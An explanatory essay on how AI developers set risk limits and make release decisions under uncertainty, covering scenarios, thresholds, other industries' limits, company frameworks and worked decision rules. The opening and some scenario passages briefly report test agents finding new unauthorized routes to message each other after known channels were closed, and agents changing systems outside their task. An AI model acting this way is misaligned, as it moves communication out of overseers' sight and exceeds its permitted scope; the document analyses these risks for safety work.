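A warning sign is useful only if someone has to act on it. OpenAI's alert in June 2026 worked, and responders traced it to the right test, but the test continued. The developer should write down who must stop the agents when a sign appears and who can allow them to restart. The restart rule should cover the general danger as well as the particular fault. OpenAI closed the communication routes it knew about and resumed its tests on July 7, but the agents had a new way to communicate the next day. A stricter rule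 would have kept the tests paused until a separate team had tried and failed to pass messages by any other route.

### Vivid stories, missing scenarios and easy tests

People may rate a detailed story as more likely than a general version of it, although each added detail can only make the story less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Carpenter and colleagues add that writers may favour dramatic events, events similar to those they already know, or risks in their own field.

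Underwriters can check themselves by estimating the general event, such as "agents disable 1,000 hospitals", before and after they read the story. A higher second estimate is reasonable if the story showed them a way the event could happen that they had overlooked. If they can't name a new fact that changed their minds, they should go back to the first estimate.

No list of scenarios can be complete, however many are written. Two teams can roughly estimate how many are missing by writing lists separately and comparing them, as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many appear in a second catch. Suppose each team writes 40 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's scenarios. If it found a quarter of all scenarios, there are about 160, of which the teams have written 70 and missed 90.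 The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of and overlook the same things. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who write many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining unknown risk, whereas people who have written none may assume it is large.

A developer that chooses its own test can choose one it will pass, or improve only the defences that the test covers. The Treasury makes this harder for insurers by changing the imaginary attack every year. AI developers could let outsiders choose the scenarios and reveal them only when the test begins.

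Another reason for secrecy is that criminals could learn from a published catastrophe scenario, and an AI system working against its overseers could learn which actions they are prepared to detect. But other developers can't learn from a secret scenario, and the public can't judge whether the test was demanding. A developer could publish the general type of each scenario and whether its barriers held, and give the full details to outside testers who can say whether the test was hard enough.

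## Choosing whether to release when the evidence is mixed

When a developer has to decide whether to release a model, its tests, estimates and drills may have produced a failure rate for scenario A (a seriously harmful answer in ordinary traffic), a wide range of probabilities for scenario B (a ransomware loss above $100 million) and only a list of tested barriers for scenario C (damage by a route nobody has described). The developer needs limits to compare these results with, and a rule for deciding when the evidence doesn't show whether the model is within them.

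### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Evaluators can check a capability threshold by testing the model alone, but a risk threshold also requires them to show how much harm the release would add. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that a risk threshold could require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a given amount of damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

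A developer that sets a limit on risk can measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, so it is less likely to guard closely against one while tolerating a larger risk from the other. It also has to set the limit before it sees the estimate, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the analysts found is acceptable. Capability thresholds tend not to account for the likelihood of harm, so they can be too strict when few attackers could get access to the model or when the attackers' targets are well defended.

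Risk estimates are much less reliable than test scores, which is the main drawback of basing a release decision on them. A developer that knows the risk limit also has a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate the probability of each step towards the harm, so that nobody controls the overall estimate.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a developer decides that a new model may add at most 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a ransomware loss above $100 million. (These figures are invented.) Its analysts estimate that a model solving 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks would add 1 point, one solving 60 percent would add 2, and one solving 80 percent would add 5. The developer should then set the capability threshold at 60 percent, or slightly lower to leave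 a margin for error. Testers can check each new model against that score without estimating the risk again.

The capability threshold is only as reliable as the risk model used to set it. If the number of ransomware gangs doubled and nothing else changed, a model that solved 60 percent of the tasks would add about 4 points instead of 2. The developer would have to lower the threshold even though no model had improved.

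While risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want both kinds of threshold to inform decisions rather than determine them. For instance, an estimate above the limit could require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to commission more external tests. This is a reasonable compromise, but the developer can still release the model after taking those steps unless someone else has a veto.

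### Numerical limits in other industries

American aviation rules set a limit of one per billion flight-hours on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. An AI developer can't simply copy that figure, because the number of failures it allows depends on the amount of activity. If AI agents worked for a billion hours a year, the same limit would allow an average of one catastrophic failure every year.

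British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, Britain usually requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer could similarly refuse to release a model if its risk is above an upper limit, and add safeguards if the risk is between the upper and lower limits.

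Dutch nuclear rules are stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be. The maximum yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. A rule like this would distinguish between two AI models with the same expected loss if only one could cause a catastrophe.

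There is little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report yearly probability limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit it wanted.

The limit must also cover a fixed set of scenarios. American regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from rocket launches (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI developer applied a 2 percent limit to each scenario separately, it could split one scenario with a 10 percent risk into ten variants of 1 percent each, and all ten would pass.

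Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. In their example, an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95 percent chance unacceptable, while for a serious harm, a 1 percent chance might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. They think cybercrime suits numerical tiers because people already report many attacks and AI will probably cause minor damage before major damage.

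One proposal is to define tiers by written scenarios where the margin of error would be too large, as it may be for loss of control over AI. The full scenario is the highest tier, and partial versions are lower tiers. For scenario C, a developer might define a low tier as agents leaving each other unauthorized messages and a higher tier as agents changing systems outside their task.

Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error. Suppose the unacceptable tier begins at a yearly probability of 5 percent. The developer should treat anything above 2.5 percent as unacceptable if estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, and anything above 0.5 percent if they are often wrong by a factor of ten. In the earlier ransomware illustration, the yearly chance of a very large loss was 2 percent even without AI, so a 0.5 percent limit makes sense only if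 it applies to the risk the model adds.

### Current practice in companies

No major developer has published a limit that combines a probability with a severity. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41 percent, xAI 31 percent and the others between 4 and 29 percent. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

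Several companies defined severe harm. OpenAI's framework described it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. Google DeepMind linked its critical capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define either term. It also set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

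These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not whether the promises are adequate or the companies keep them. They cover frameworks from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, but it gives the overall ratings in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. In June, it corrected a system card's summary, which had described this risk as "low" although the detailed section said "very low".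 In August, the company raised its rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

The company evidently treats the two ratings as different, but readers can't tell by how much. Anthropic said the August change reflected increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The one-word rating therefore combines how likely the harm is with how sure the company is, so readers can't tell whether the central estimate rose or the range around it widened.

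Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that it is "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, based on four lines of argument. Two support "unlikely" and two support "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 40 percent. If the four lines are independent and the starting odds are even, the combined probability is about 2.7 percent. If they all draw on the same evidence, it could remain near 20 percent. Either result could be described as "very unlikely" or "unlikely", but the two may call for different decisions.

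Outside reviewers have questioned some of the reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though the risk may still be very low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post from late October 2026, notes that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an AISI cybersecurity incident involving one of its models when it published the August report.

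In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It classified Astra as Critical the following month. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 2 percent or 90 percent, so it can't be used to calculate an expected loss. But it can be used to trigger safeguards, because the developer has to act unless it can show that the capability is absent.

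But such a trigger becomes harder to avoid as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Once nearly every new model triggers the same safeguards, the threshold no longer helps a developer choose between models, and the developer has to estimate the remaining risk.

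### Current practice in law

European rules come closer to requiring a probability. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may give the estimate as a category such as "unlikely" instead of a number. Stelling and colleagues explain that signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and that signatories must supply their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

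California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, among other criteria, but the law sets no maximum probability for such a risk. Scenario B could happen several times without any single loss reaching $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

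Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. It would be easier to show that a developer broke a promise to add no more than 2 percentage points of risk than a promise to keep the risk "low". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state rules may also change. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would replace much of state law with federal rules.

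### A release decision with invented losses

Suppose a developer has to choose between releasing a model, releasing it with restrictions and delaying it. Attackers gain little from the model in the benign case and a lot in the severe case, which has probability p. The losses in the table are invented point values that combine harm with forgone benefits.

| Option | Loss in the benign case | Loss in the severe case | Expected loss |
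|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Restricted release | 5 | 30 | 5 + 25p |
| Delay | 25 | 10 | 25 − 15p |

The loss from delay is 25 in the benign case because users go without a useful and fairly safe model. The loss is smaller in the severe case because the model would have brought smaller net benefits.

A developer that minimises expected loss is indifferent between release and restriction when their expected losses are equal:

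100p = 5 + 25p, so p = 5 ÷ 75 ≈ 6.7%

For restriction and delay, the balance point is:

5 + 25p = 25 − 15p, so p = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

Release is therefore best when p is below 6.7 percent, restriction when it is between 6.7 and 50 percent, and delay when it is above 50 percent. The developer doesn't need to know whether p is 10 or 40 percent, because restriction is best at both.

A developer with no usable probability can instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, a rule known as minimax. The worst losses are 100 for release, 30 for restriction and 25 for delay, so a developer following this rule would delay.

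Another rule compares regrets. An option's regret in a given case is its loss minus the loss from the best option in that case. Release is best in the benign case, with a loss of 0, and delay is best in the severe case, with a loss of 10.

| Option | Regret in the benign case | Regret in the severe case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restricted release | 5 | 20 | 20 |
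| Delay | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Restriction has the lowest maximum regret, so it is the choice under this rule. The three rules can lead to three different choices even when the losses are the same.

The answers also depend on the losses, which may be as uncertain as the probability. If the loss from an open release in the severe case were 1,000 points instead of 100, restriction would become better than open release at a probability of 0.5 percent. If the restrictions were weak and the loss from a restricted release in the severe case were 65 points instead of 30, restriction would be best only between 12.5 and about 27 percent. Before spending more on estimating p, a developer should check whether it knows how well its restrictions work.

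### How the method of combining experts changes the answer

Suppose the only evidence about p comes from the two experts discussed earlier, who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule, which discards their disagreement, gave 0.042. At that probability, the expected loss is 4.2 for release, 6.05 for restriction and 24.4 for delay, so the developer should release.

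Yager's rule, which counts the disagreement as ignorance, gave a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. If the developer treats these as the ends of a range of probabilities, release is best at the lower end and restriction at the upper end. Delay is not best anywhere in the range. (Treating them as a range is itself an assumption, because the two figures may not be true limits.)

To choose between release and restriction, the developer has to decide how much of the unassigned 0.29 to count towards the severe case. If that share is more than about 13 percent, the probability of the severe case exceeds 0.067 and restriction is better. Splitting the 0.29 equally gives a probability of 0.175, which clearly favours restriction. Dividing it in the same proportions as the rest of the evidence gives 0.042 again, which favours release.

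Other assumptions produce other answers from the same two estimates:

| How the developer treats the estimates of 15 and 20 percent | Result | Best option by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.042 | Release |
| Yager's rule | 0.03 to 0.32 | Release or restriction |
| Simple average | 0.175 | Restriction |
| Dempster's rule, with each expert 30 percent reliable | 0.078 to 0.581 | Restriction or delay |
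| Bayes' theorem, if separate evidence raised each expert's estimate from 1 percent | 0.81 | Delay |

The method of combining the estimates can therefore determine whether the developer releases the model. A developer that wants to release could try several methods and report the one that best supports release. Koessler and colleagues' argument for setting limits in advance applies here. Before seeing the experts' estimates, the developer should choose the method and explain what it assumes about how their evidence overlaps.

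When the range of probabilities leaves two options open, a developer can compare the most it could lose by choosing each one. If p is between 0.03 and 0.32, restricting the model loses at most 2.75 points compared with the best option (at p = 0.03), while releasing it loses up to 19 points (at p = 0.32). Restriction is the safer choice here unless the developer has good reason to think that p is near the bottom of the range.

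### Choosing a rule for each scenario

Expected loss suits scenario A best because testers can estimate the failure rate and, over millions of queries, actual losses will usually be close to the average. Expected loss also suits scenario B if the whole range of estimates falls between two balance points. If the range includes a balance point, the developer can compare each option's greatest regret over the range, as in the example above.

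No probability is available for scenario C, so the developer can't use decision rules that need one. Comparing worst losses is more defensible, especially when the developer couldn't undo the damage. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall it as it could withdraw a model running on its own servers. A developer can also look for options that limit the worst loss, such as giving agents access to 20 hospitals before expanding to 2,000.

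The rule of comparing worst losses has serious weaknesses. It does not use probabilities, so it would still select delay if the severe case had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. Small differences in the losses can also change the result. If the loss from delay in the benign case were 31 points instead of 25, delay's worst loss would be slightly above that of restriction, and the rule would select restriction instead.

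Critics of precaution also point out that someone can nearly always describe a disaster that delay might cause, such as an attack that defenders would have prevented with the model's help. A developer that compares only imagined disasters therefore has no way to choose. The nuclear practice of combining an upper limit on risk with a duty to reduce risk where practicable avoids part of this problem, because it takes cost into account below the limit. But critics call that practice vague and say it can encourage harmful risk aversion. The developer also still needs an estimate of the risk to know whether it exceeds the limit.

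Minimising regret is less extreme, but adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose the developer could also cancel the model and spend the money on helping companies fix their security, at a loss of 60 in the benign case and 0 in the severe case. The smallest loss in the severe case would then be 0 instead of 10, and the greatest regret would become 100 for release, 30 for restriction, 25 for delay and 60 for cancellation. A developer minimising regret would now choose delay instead of restriction, even though cancellation has a higher greatest regret than either.

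Expected loss avoids these problems but can give too much influence to a tiny probability that nobody can check. Suppose an analyst adds a one-in-a-billion chance that an open release causes a loss of 10 billion points, and assumes that restrictions would prevent it. This adds 10 points to the expected loss from release, which is enough to make restriction the better choice however small p is. Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would fix this but would give developers another reason to split scenarios into smaller parts.

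A total also doesn't show who bears the losses. The developer earns the revenue from a release, while a hospital that never used the model may suffer an attack carried out with it. Comparing losses with benefits requires measuring the benefits, which is difficult when they are spread across many people. Maritime regulators once estimated benefits from company revenues, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, partly because the public bears so much of the harm.

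### Paying for more evidence

The developer can also postpone the choice and run another test. If p is 15 percent, restriction is the best option, with an expected loss of 8.75. If the developer could learn for certain which case applied, it would release in the benign case and delay in the severe case, for an expected loss of 1.5. Perfect information would therefore be worth 7.25 points.

A real test makes mistakes. If it identified each case correctly 90 percent of the time, a reassuring result would lower p from 15 to about 2 percent and lead to release. A worrying result would raise p to about 61 percent and lead to delay. The expected loss would fall from 8.75 to about 5, so the developer should run the test if doing so adds less than about 3.8 points of loss, including any loss from waiting.

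By the same reasoning, a test is not worth running before a release if none of its possible results would change the developer's choice, though it may still help with later decisions.

### Risk that other developers would cause anyway

Some developers compare the risk of release with the risk from models that are already available. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports this comparison by arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

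In the worked example, this argument means that the loss from delay in the severe case should be well above 10, because delay prevents little harm if rivals' models would give attackers nearly the same help. The argument is sound for a single decision if the developer is right about its rivals. But suppose ten developers each add a 1 percent yearly chance of the same catastrophe. Each could correctly point out that the other nine already create a yearly risk of about 8.6 percent and that its own contribution is small, but together they would create a yearly risk of about 9.6 percent.

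Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. The company must report the remaining risk in absolute terms and explain whether the benefits justify it. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the risk report. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

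### What to report for each scenario

Anthropic's policy already requires its risk reports to cover the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for going ahead. It doesn't require a numerical range or a finding that would reverse the decision. For each scenario, a developer should state:

- **Evidence:** which tests, records or experts it relied on, which version of the model they concern, and who had a financial interest in the result.
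- **Range:** the lowest and highest estimates that informed critics would defend, with and without the model, or a plain statement that no usable probability exists.
- **Assumptions:** the ones that would change the decision if they were wrong, including how well the safeguards work and how the developer combined conflicting estimates.
- **Decision rule:** the limit or rule it applied, when it chose it, and which option each end of the range favours.
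- **Conditions for reopening the decision:** the finding that would trigger a new review, who watches for it, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

The table shows short entries for the three scenarios, using invented figures from earlier examples.

| | Scenario A: harmful answer | Scenario B: ransomware loss | Scenario C: undescribed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 300 million checked answers, none seriously harmful | Crime records, hacking tests and expert estimates | Stress tests of barriers in written scenarios |
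| Range | Zero to 1 in 100 million per query | 1.2 to 16.5 percent a year with AI; central estimate 5.8 percent, against 2 percent without AI | No usable probability; $80 million in damage if the main barrier holds, $8 billion if it fails |
| Main assumption | Test queries resemble real traffic | The share of attacks that cause very large losses | The barriers fail independently |
| Reopen if | One failure occurs, or the model gains a new use | Gangs make more attempts than predicted, or a way around the safeguards becomes public | Agents find a new way to communicate, or staff fail a shutdown drill |

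A condition for reopening the release decision is most useful if it can be met before the harm occurs. In scenario B, a ransomware loss above $100 million would come too late, but a rise in attempted attacks might leave time to restrict the model. Anthropic described a similar problem in the share-offering documents it filed on October 26, 2026. The company measures the pace of its AI development with lagging indicators and might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, according to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026).

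The company had also recently delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. A developer can therefore reopen a decision well before release, when it has no finished model to test. The conditions for reopening a decision must be ones the developer can check at that stage, such as whether its security is ready.

Developers also need to check that the safeguards they rely on still work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company had previously missed. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a release depends on a filter, the developer should state who checks that the filter is running, how often, and how long a failure may last before the company restricts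 the model.
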